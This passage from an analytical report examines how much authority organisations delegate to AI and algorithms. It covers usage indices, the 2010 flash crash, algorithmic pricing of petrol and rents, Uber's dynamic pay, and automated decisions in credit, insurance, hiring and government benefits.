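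In the open index, as in Anthropic's findings, AI use was concentrated in programming, finance, business and the arts, and was surprisingly low in law. But only 0.4 percent of occupations in the open index used AI for at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4 percent in Anthropic's first study.

Much of this tenfold gap may come from the data, because WildChat is smaller and many of its chats involve old models such as GPT-3.5. Somerstep and colleagues lowered the number of chats needed for a task to count, but this adjustment can't fully make up for a different group of users. The gap shows that estimates of depth depend heavily on whose chats researchers count and where they set the threshold.

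The matching is also imprecise. Somerstep and colleagues tested whether the search programs place tasks close together when O*NET does. The program in Anthropic's first study scored 0.20 and their own scored 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement. These errors matter more for claims about individual tasks than for claims about broad groups such as "programming".

Murugan and colleagues estimated how exposed jobs in 141 countries are to AI without using any company's logs, and their estimates predicted the usage figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A 0.10 higher exposure score was associated with 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. The match makes it unlikely that the companies' country figures are badly wrong. It doesn't show that exposure causes use, because countries with more office jobs are also richer.

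Business payments offer evidence that doesn't depend on AI companies or on managers' memories. Ramp, a US company that provides payment cards and bill-paying software to businesses, counts how many of its customers pay for AI products. The adoption rate it reports has run well above the Census Bureau's, probably mainly because of who its customers are. Businesses that choose a young financial technology company tend to be keen on new software, and many are technology firms themselves. Payment data leave out the free chatbots that many employees use and the AI features inside ordinary software subscriptions, but they include AI subscriptions that nobody uses. They are most useful for following the same businesses over time.

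### A tenth of one percent of world output

Sales figures allow a rough estimate of scale. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters, also citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so in billions of dollars:

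(70 + 65) / 120,000 ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.11 percent

The inputs are uncertain. Annualised revenue scales up revenue from a short recent period to a whole year, so neither company has received these sums in twelve months. Reports in mid-August had put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion, which would lower the result to 0.09 percent. Either way, customers spend about a tenth of one percent of world output on the two best-known suppliers of generative AI. Even if all other suppliers sold ten times as much, the total would be a little over 1 percent.

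This limits how much customers can be spending on generative AI, but the technology could be worth more to them than they spend. A programmer who pays $20 a month and saves ten hours gets far more than $20 of value, and most people who use chatbots pay nothing.

The estimate is an even worse guide to AI's influence. Suppose a lender sends a mortgage file of 20,000 tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text) to a model that charges $5 per million tokens. Reading the file costs ten cents. If the lender follows the model's recommendation on a $300,000 loan, the loan is three million times the cost of reading the file. If the model's price fell, the revenue figure would shrink, but the model would have just as much influence over the loan.

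### Work that leaves no record

Anthropic's data omit many of its business customers. The index covers only API requests sent directly to Anthropic, while large companies can also use Claude through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If these cloud customers use AI differently from direct customers, the published shares don't describe business use of Claude as a whole.

Usage logs can also miss the work done by programs that Claude has written. A tool that sorts invoices may run for years without contacting Claude again, and the log will contain only the session in which an employee built it. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes interviews at 58 of Anthropic's US business customers, in which 80 of the 100 internal tools people described in detail automated tasks that someone used to do by hand. The researchers chose the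 companies for variety, so 80 percent is not an estimate for businesses in general.

Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without sending anything back to the makers. Somerstep and colleagues used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to sort their 1.67 million chats. If they ran it on their own computers, OpenAI has no log of the work and received no payment for it. When companies train models in-house, their use of those models doesn't appear in a supplier's records either.

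AI companies' usage and sales records don't cover older machine learning, such as fraud filters and credit scores. If a bank stopped all its employees from using Claude and ChatGPT, it would disappear from both companies' logs, but it could still use software to screen card payments and refuse some of them.

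## Prices, trades and pay set by algorithms

Trading firms, petrol stations and landlords can let software set their prices without buying anything from OpenAI or Anthropic, so those companies' usage logs don't cover it. But exchanges time-stamp every trade, petrol stations publish their prices, and Uber stores the details of every trip. Researchers can use records like these to estimate what changed when software took over, which they can rarely do with surveys or usage logs.

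### Execution and market making

Most trading programs do one of two jobs. The first, done by execution algorithms, is to carry out a decision somebody has already made. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, offering them all at once would push the price down, so the program splits the order into small pieces and sells them over several hours. A simple version sells a number of shares equal to a fixed percentage of those traded in the last minute. Machine learning can improve on this by forecasting how many shares will trade in the next few minutes, or how far each piece will move the price. The fund's manager still decides what to sell and can cancel the unsold part of the order.

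A market-making algorithm trades for the firm that runs it. It continuously offers to buy a share at, for example, $99.99 and to sell it at $100.01, and the firm earns two cents whenever traders accept both offers. The firm can lose money if it buys many shares just before the price drops. A written rule can reduce this risk, for instance by lowering both prices by a cent for every thousand shares the firm holds, which attracts buyers and deters sellers. Machine learning can forecast which way the price will move next. Each offer may last only a fraction of a second, so nobody approves them individually, and firms delegate more authority to market-making algorithms than to execution algorithms. People set the limits on how much the program may hold and lose.

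EU law treats trading as algorithmic if a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human intervention. Software that only routes orders or processes completed trades doesn't count. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) discusses this boundary. The software doesn't have to learn, so a program that sells 500 shares every ten minutes qualifies.

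Official estimates of how much trading is automated tend to cover only high-frequency trading, in which programs place orders within tiny fractions of a second. The term has no precise legal definition in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), and estimates depend on the definition researchers use. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's market regulator, examined 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013. CMS's *ESMA* (2014), a law firm's note, reports that high-frequency trading made up between 24 and 43 percent of the value traded. The lower figure counts only specialist firms, while the higher one counts any firm that changes or cancels orders very quickly, including investment banks.

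WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report* puts high-frequency trading at about 60 percent of orders but 22 percent of value, slightly different from the results in ESMA's research. Fast traders cancel most of their orders, so their share of orders is much larger than their share of value. All these figures are more than a decade old, and none separates machine learning from fixed rules. They also leave out slower execution programs, so the share of trading that was algorithmic in the legal sense must have been higher.

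Regulators have begun to ask about that difference. In February, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national supervisors with a section on AI, which it says trading firms now use extensively. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, a firm's compliance staff should have at least a general understanding of its trading systems, and the firm should be able to explain how AI affects those systems' decisions. The briefing is not binding. According to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 3* (2026), ESMA also published an article that month on AI use in securities markets, based on a summer 2025 survey in which firms reported their own use. Like the other business surveys, this one is better at measuring whether firms use AI than how much authority they give it.

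### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, broadly conclude in their *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) that algorithmic trading has made it easier and cheaper to trade in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. The best-documented case of such stress is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

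At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The trader could have sold them as one block or managed the sale personally, but chose an algorithm, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

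High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, high-frequency programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. Volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Because of the 9 percent rule, the algorithm sold faster as the panic worsened. Under that rule, a program would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 had traded, and 7,200 after a minute in which 80,000 had.

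The E-mini fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. The fund's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Meanwhile, some individual stocks were still falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40.

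Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could react. None of this required machine learning. One program followed a single written instruction, chosen by a person who left out a price limit. The damage came from the way that program interacted with others, which unconnected people had written for different purposes.

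People had also written the rule that stopped the fall. Five seconds is too short to discuss whether to halt a market, so the decision had to be made in advance. But Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash* notes that the circuit breakers meant to stop the whole US market never triggered. Many firms also had their own pauses, which can remove buyers just when a market is short of them. The SEC and the exchanges later introduced pauses for individual stocks whose prices move too far. People still control fast markets, but much of that control now consists of limits set before trading starts.

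Outsiders have few ways to check how well these limits work. After Kirilenko and colleagues published their first results, the CFTC cut off academic access to the relevant data.

### How a pricing program responds to rivals

A shop's pricing program repeatedly collects rivals' prices, for example from their websites, uses them with the shop's own costs and sales to calculate a new price, and publishes it. The simplest kind, called a repricer, applies a written rule such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below cost plus 5 percent".

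Even repricing software that only matches rivals' prices can keep prices high. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for €10. Each kettle costs them €8, and each shop sells 100 a day, for a profit of €200. If one shop cuts its price to €9.50 and takes all the customers for a day, it sells 200 kettles at a profit of €1.50 each and earns €300. But if the other shop's repricer matches the cut within minutes, the customers split evenly again and the first shop earns only €150. A shop that expects this won't cut its price. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, cite two empirical studies in which repricers led to higher prices, although most repricers can't learn.

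Learning programs set prices by trying various ones, recording the profit from each and gradually favouring the most profitable. In many computer simulations, such programs have settled on high prices without instructions to collude. Evidence from real markets is much scarcer. Before their own study of rents, Calder-Wang and Kim knew of only one study, of German petrol stations, that tested for algorithmic collusion outside the laboratory.

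### German petrol stations

Petrol suits such a test because neighbouring stations sell nearly the same product. According to trade publications, pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what then happened to stations' margins, the difference between what stations charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

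No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from how stations set prices. They looked for structural breaks, which are abrupt, lasting changes, in signs of automated pricing such as how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. For example, a station that used to change its price four times a day and follow its neighbour after two hours might suddenly change it ten times a day and follow within minutes. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became available, which supports the method.

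Stations that adopted the software might also differ from those that didn't. For example, a station could buy the software just before a neighbour closes, then earn higher margins because it has one less competitor. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by each of its stations, since a brand is unlikely to introduce software across the country because of events on one road.

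The effect depended on the competition:

- Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adoption.
- Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted, as Assad and colleagues put it in a 2020 version of the paper.
- Adoption raised margins more in competitive markets generally, according to a summary of the study by two of its authors, Clark and Ershov.

Margins rose only at stations with competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped owners judge how much drivers would pay, stations without rivals should have gained too.

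The study is less informative about whether AI was responsible. Clark and Ershov describe the software as AI-driven, unlike older rule-based pricing. But a faster rule-based program would leave the same break in a station's prices, and as the kettle example shows, speed alone can remove the reason to undercut a rival. It seems safer to attribute the higher margins to fast software in markets with few sellers. A station or its brand can presumably still switch the program off or limit its prices. Drivers can go elsewhere, but that helps less when the station across the road uses the same kind of software.

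### Rent-setting software

Large US landlords often buy software that recommends a rent for each apartment, and most of them buy it from one company, RealPage. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimates that landlords use a RealPage pricing algorithm for nearly one in four rentals in multifamily buildings, and for at least 10 percent of all rentals.

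Calder-Wang and Kim used sources such as press releases and archived surveys to find when management companies adopted such software, then matched those dates with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They set out two ways the software could change rents. It could help a landlord respond faster to the market, or it could recommend rents that maximise the combined profit of all its users, as if they were coordinating. In a boom, both would raise rents and leave more apartments empty. In a recession the predictions differ, because a landlord who responds faster should cut rents sooner.

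Landlords who used the software responded faster to the recession. From 2008 to 2010, they charged less than similar buildings without it and filled more of their apartments, so the software meant lower rents for some tenants. In the recovery from 2014 to 2016, they charged more and filled fewer.

Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Adopters charged more and had more empty apartments where many nearby buildings used the same program. A faster response to the market can't explain this combination by itself, but differences in landlords' costs might. They therefore also estimated how renters in ten cities choose between buildings, and used the estimates to calculate the rents that would maximise each landlord's own profit and those that would maximise the joint profit of landlords using the program.

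Suppose a higher rent would make ten tenants leave one building, and four of them would move to another building that uses the same pricing software. The first landlord, acting alone, would count ten lost tenants, but someone maximising the two buildings' joint profit would count only six and so would choose a higher rent than the landlord would.

Actual rents were closer to those that would maximize joint profit. This held for users of RealPage's program and, separately, for users of its main rival, LRO, until RealPage bought LRO in 2017. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant coordination between users of different programs, and the result for the merged company was not significant either. They estimated an average markup from coordination of $25 a month per apartment in 2019, across 4.2 million apartments. Their total is about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 × 12 × 4.2 million comes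 to $1.26 billion.

A $25 markup may be modest because apartment buildings are usually close to full. If the building next door has few empty apartments, it can't take many of a landlord's tenants, so coordinating prices removes less competition.

Coordination appeared only among customers of the same supplier, which suggests that the common supplier and the data it held mattered more than the software's ability to learn. Software that had learned to collude by watching the market could have done so with users of the rival program as well. The evidence is indirect, though. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithms and do not claim to explain how the coordination arose. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a related draft by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), tries to separate the two explanations, because pooling information can change the rents landlords charge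 even without collusion.

Tenants and others began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024 and settled in November 2025. The settlement restricts the software's use of competing landlords' private data, so it targets data sharing more than machine learning. Cases by several states, and against other suppliers such as Yardi, were still under way in early 2026.

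In the private litigation against RealPage, the court applied the "rule of reason", under which a court weighs the actual harm to competition. It could instead have treated the arrangement as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) gives "incomplete delegation to the algorithm" as one of the court's reasons, meaning that landlords could depart from the recommended rent. Landlords therefore kept formal control over rents, but the software set them in practice if landlords rarely overruled it.

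### Prices for one customer at a time

Pricing software can also charge people different prices based on what a company knows about them. Bharwani, Jones and colleagues (2026) say in *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* that AI is expanding such "surveillance-based pricing" and that algorithmic pricing makes travel more expensive. They wrote the report for Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that wants stronger oversight of these companies.

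Testing this sort of claim requires an audit. An auditor could check the price of the same product at the same moment from two accounts that differ in one respect, such as purchase history, and repeat this many times. She would also need to compare pairs of identical accounts, because companies run random price experiments that may show two shoppers different prices even if the software knows nothing about either of them. Prices that change with the time of day or the number of seats left don't count as individually tailored either.

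Without such a comparison, a list of different prices doesn't show why they differ, and much of the public argument about tailored prices and pay is over the reason.

### Uber drivers before and after dynamic pay

When Uber started in the United Kingdom, a fare depended on the time and distance of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed share, at first 20 percent and later 25 percent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London. Software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, based on the route, the time, how likely either person is to cancel, and other factors Uber does not disclose. At least part of the system probably uses machine learning, since it has to predict cancellations.

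In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined over 1.5 million Uber trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers requested their records from Uber under data protection law, and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange collected them. The researchers therefore had Uber's own data on fares and pay rather than drivers' recollections.

| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
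|---|---|---|---|
| Including time spent waiting for a trip | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Both rows show pay adjusted for inflation, before drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance. Dividing the first row by the second gives the share of time on the app that drivers spent driving to or carrying passengers, which fell from about 60 percent in the year before the change to 53 percent in the year after. On these averages, roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay while driving.

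Longer waits may have nothing to do with AI. Drivers who discussed the data with the researchers blamed an influx of new drivers, and Uber has little reason to limit the number of drivers because it doesn't pay them for waiting. A company that charged a fixed price per mile could also have recruited too many. Uber's market power and its definition of working time look more important than the pricing software for this part of the fall.

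Among the 114 drivers with records for the whole two years, average hourly pay fell for 93 and rose for 21. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the study was not designed to show cause. Passenger demand, traffic and the workforce changed in the same period and could also have affected pay. The drivers had volunteered, perhaps because they were already unhappy with Uber. In its press release, *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), the University of Oxford says that dynamic pricing "has led to" higher fares and lower earnings, a stronger claim than the paper's evidence supports.

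### Uber's share of the fare

After media reports that it kept as much as 47 percent of some fares, Uber said that its weekly average was not that high and that its share had been stable for many years. The drivers' data is consistent with this on average, as Uber's mean share was still 25 percent after the change. But the median rose to 29 percent. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

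Binns and colleagues found that Uber kept a higher share of the fare on expensive trips, and that drivers earned less per minute on those trips. Uber's average share per trip can therefore stay the same while its share of total fares rises. For example, if Uber keeps £1 of a £10 fare (10 percent) and £16 of a £40 fare (40 percent), its average share is 25 percent, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34 percent.

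They also found that what Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 in the period up to February 2022 to £11.70 from March 2023. They don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation. British prices rose steeply between the two periods, so the real increase may have been much smaller.

Setting a different split for each trip would be impractical without software, so dynamic pricing is probably more to blame here than for the longer waits. But varying the split doesn't require machine learning, since a written rule that took 10 percent of cheap fares and 40 percent of expensive ones would have the same result.

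The study's claim that pay became less predictable is weaker. The researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips and tested them on later years. Models trained on 2022 trips failed completely to predict pay in 2023. But a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79 percent of the variation in pay in 2023, and one trained on 2023 trips did well in 2024. If pay had stopped following patterns that drivers could learn, neither model should have worked. The researchers note that Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022, and this might explain part of the 2022 models' failure.

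### Tailored pay and the right to refuse

Some critics say Uber and similar companies work out the lowest pay each worker will accept. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, says companies use dynamic pay to constantly test what workers will accept. The legal scholar Veena Dubal argued in 2023 that companies use data on workers' habits and earnings targets to personalise pay. One driver told her he suspected the app had held back rides when he was one trip short of a $100 bonus. Uber disputed her findings, according to Popular Information's *How companies are using AI to pay workers as little as possible*.

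The British audit compared drivers' pay before and after the change. Drivers who accepted more of the trips they were offered seem to have done somewhat better, but the audit did not test whether Uber would offer two drivers different pay for the same trip at the same moment. Popular Information reports that studies of delivery platforms have found workers receiving different offers for the same job. Those findings are stronger evidence than a driver's suspicion, but they don't show whether the software used personal data or the company was running a random test.

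Popular Information also repeats an estimate by Worker Info Exchange that algorithmic pay cost Uber drivers worldwide $8.7 billion in the year to March 2025. The calculation uses the Oxford data, so it extends results from 258 volunteers in one country to drivers in cities with different laws, fares and competitors. The estimate also holds only if the algorithm caused the fall in pay.

Drivers have some of the least power to override the systems in this section. A fund can cancel an order and a landlord can set a different rent, but a driver can only accept or refuse the trip. Some drivers in the Oxford project suspected that refusing trips would bring them fewer offers, and felt forced to accept. Uber's managers can still change the formula or return to fixed rates, so the company has not lost control over pay. To give employees some control too, California's legislature passed a bill that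 would have required employers to tell them before using AI for major decisions about pay and allowed them to appeal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, calling it unfocused and overly broad.

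## Automated decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and benefits

People refused a loan, an insurance policy, a job or a benefit rarely learn how much software contributed to the decision, and the organisation has little reason to tell them. Regulators can make insurers fill in a questionnaire, courts can order companies to hand over documents, and some governments publish lists of their own systems. These sources reveal more about how much authority organisations give software than general business surveys do, although many still rely on organisations to describe themselves.

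### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth survey the Bank has run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers. Of the 196 firms that answered, 86 percent used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024 and 58 percent in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Part of the rise could come from a different mix of firms, since only 118 answered in 2024. The questions also changed, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

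A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which covered AI agents:

- 80 percent had agents that support a person's decision.
- 46 percent had agents that carry out actions within set rules.
- 22 percent had agents that need human approval only for certain actions.
- 2 percent had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

The later survey's figure of 2 percent for full autonomy represents two of 105 firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also reports 2 percent, but as a share of all AI uses instead of firms. It found that 55 percent of uses involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24 percent (about 13 percent of all uses) made a range of decisions alone but left critical or ambiguous ones to a person. The matching 2 percent figures don't show that autonomy has stayed flat,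 because a firm with one autonomous agent among 200 systems counts fully in the later survey and hardly at all in the earlier one.

Neither figure measures how many customers the software affects. A fraud model that screens every card payment at a large bank counts as one use, the same as a program that summarises meetings. In 2024, firms rated 16 percent of their uses as high in "materiality", a measure of impact that can include the number of customers, but the autonomy figures don't separate these uses from the rest.

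The questions about agents also leave out much of the software that decides on loans. No more than 9 percent of firms had or planned agents for sensitive tasks such as making payments or approving customer outcomes. The most common type of model in 2024, at 32 percent of uses, was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A bank can use a model like this to turn a credit history into a score, then apply a written cut-off to refuse the loan, all without an agent.

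*The Mills Review*, from the FCA, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The 2026 survey supports this for routine work, since nearly half of the firms have agents that act within set rules. It shows little sign yet of the same change in decisions about customers.

Many firms have only a limited understanding of the AI they buy. Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of systems in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. Their share of the systems that firms rated highly material rose from 35 to 53 percent. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 77 percent of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built, but only 24 percent did so for systems they had bought. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81 percent relied on contracts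 and the supplier's assurances. A contract may get a bank compensation if a model fails, but it won't help staff judge whether the model was right to turn down a particular customer.

The 2024 question covered all the AI a firm used, and 34 percent of firms said they understood it completely, while 46 percent said they understood it only partially. Firms also named "embedded or 'hidden' models" among the risks they expected to grow most. Banks may therefore be unaware of some of the AI that their customers never see.

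Firms check their systems less after launch than before it. In 2026, 94 percent had policies or standards for AI, but only around half reported continuous monitoring or periodic reviews. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some firms had introduced AI before deciding who was responsible for it, which left no clear way to challenge its decisions when problems appeared.

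### Mortgage underwriting since 1995

Lenders handed much of this work to software long before today's AI agents. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy huge numbers of American mortgages from lenders, introduced the programs Desktop Underwriter and Loan Prospector. A lender enters the borrower's income, debts and credit record and the value of the property. The program estimates the risk with a statistical model fitted to earlier loans, and uses written rules to check whether the loan qualifies for purchase. Within minutes it either approves the loan or refers it to a human underwriter.

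The lender can still refuse an approved borrower, or lend to one the program has referred. But a lender that plans to sell the loan has a strong reason to follow the program, because the buyer wrote it.

Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, found that Freddie Mac's program predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters and approved more applicants, especially from groups that lenders had underserved. All three worked for Freddie Mac, which had an interest in that result. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, provides more independent evidence from car loans. A lender randomly assigned applications to a human underwriter or a program, and the program's loans earned about 10 percent more profit and were about 7 percent less likely to default. Delegating the decision therefore benefited the lender, though it may not have benefited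 borrowers.

Since 2018, US mortgage lenders have had to report which automated underwriting system they used and its result. The public data includes the system's name but not the result, so outsiders can see how widely lenders use the software but not how often they depart from its recommendation.

### Insurance, line by line

US states regulate insurance, and their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), has coordinated surveys of four lines of business. The states conducted the life and health surveys under their legal powers to examine companies. According to DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues in *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, the states agreed not to use life insurers' answers to judge whether a company had obeyed the law, which gave insurers one less reason to hide things.

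The first three rows below come from the presentation *Life Insurance AI/ML Survey Results* (Gaffney, 2023), and the last row comes from the memo *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025). The last column gives the share of pricing and underwriting models that automate decisions.

| Line | Published | Insurers answering | Use, plan or explore AI | Models that automate |
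|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | 38% |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | 47% |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | 48% |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | – |

The fourth column overstates use because it includes insurers that were only exploring AI. Fewer than half of the life insurers were using it. Among health insurers, 84 percent were using it, according to an NAIC press release (2025).

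The surveys also used different definitions for different lines of insurance. The life and health surveys counted generalised linear models, a family of simple statistical methods that includes logistic regression, but the car and home surveys did not. Car insurers have long used such models to set premiums, so their 88 percent would probably have been even higher under the life insurance definition.

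The last column is more useful for judging how much authority insurers have delegated to software. The NAIC defines automation as no human intervention when the decision takes effect. In "augmentation" the model suggests an answer and a person decides, and in "support" it provides information without suggesting an answer. Nearly half of the pricing and underwriting models at home and life insurers meet the definition of automation.

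The surveys measure different things, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the 2 percent in British finance. The British figure covers every use of AI, including back-office ones, while the American figures cover only the models that set prices and choose customers. A model that assigns each applicant to a risk class within limits set by staff might count as "automation" in the American survey but not as "fully autonomous" in the British one. In the American survey, insurers could also describe models they had not yet introduced. Among home insurers, the most common use was in claims, at 54 percent, compared with 35 percent for setting rates, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*.

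Customers have few ways to check these models. Outside companies developed 54 percent of life insurers' pricing and underwriting models. For such models, fewer than half of the life insurers went beyond what credit-reporting law requires in telling people how their data was used, and fewer than half let people correct that data.

Prior authorisation requires a health insurer to agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Of the 76 surveyed insurers that sold individual plans, 52 reported AI for approving these requests and nine reported it for denying them. The 52 probably include companies that were only planning or exploring its use, because prior authorisation had the lowest rate of AI in production of the ten areas surveyed, at 29 percent.

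Even so, the gap between 52 and nine suggests that insurers prefer to automate approvals rather than denials. This is safer for patients, since a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment. But the software can still affect denials. If it approves the easy requests at once, the reviewer knows that every request she sees is one the software would not approve.

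### Allegations and findings on denied care

Lawsuits have focused on denials. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment, overriding patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

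The complaint puts the program's error rate at 90 percent because patients won more than nine in ten of their appeals. It also claims that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. At those rates, patients appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won about 18. Nobody tested the other 9,980, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90 percent figure doesn't establish the error rate for all denials.

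In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, holding that they were displaced by the law on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. He let the families pursue their claims for breach of contract and bad faith, but did not decide whether any of the claims were true.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a Senate subcommittee report that drew on insurers' internal documents, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews over this period. The figures don't show how much of the increase the software caused, because the company could also have told its staff to be stricter.

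The most informative evidence about authority comes from the journalists Ross and Herman (2023), who reported for the medical news site STAT that managers had set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours either way. If the report is accurate, employees formally made the decisions but had little freedom to disagree with the program.

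### Hiring software and the Workday case

Employers use software to sort applications before anyone reads them. For *Hidden Workers*, Fuller, Raman and colleagues (2021) surveyed executives in the United States, Britain and Germany and found that more than 90 percent of employers used such software to filter or rank candidates. Much of this was rule-based automation, such as rejecting anyone with a gap of more than six months on their CV. Eighty-eight percent of the employers agreed that the process rejected qualified, highly skilled candidates because they didn't match the exact criteria.

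Attempts to force employers to disclose more have had little success. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. More than 18 may have used such tools, because the law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

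The best evidence of what automation changes comes from a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel (2025), *Voice AI in Firms*. A recruitment company assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, but the AI interviews still changed who got hired. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers and were 17 percent more likely to still be in the job after a month. The result may not apply to jobs where a standard interview reveals less about the applicant.

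The most closely watched legal case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was turned down every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers control their own hiring.

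In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Mobley could sue Workday as an agent of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she let the age claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not find in either ruling that the software discriminates. According to a court filing by Workday, employers rejected some 1.1 billion applications using its tools in the period at issue. That number includes applications that a recruiter read and turned down by clicking a button, so it is not a count of automated decisions.

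### Government lists and the Robodebt scheme

The yearly inventory of AI in US federal agencies is the closest thing to a public register of government systems. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, and agencies classified 227 of them, about 13 percent, as affecting people's rights or safety. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110, and that generative AI uses had risen from 32 to 282. Some of that growth could come from more thorough reporting.

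The federal definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. An American version of Robodebt, one of the most damaging automated schemes on record, would therefore not have to appear in the inventory.

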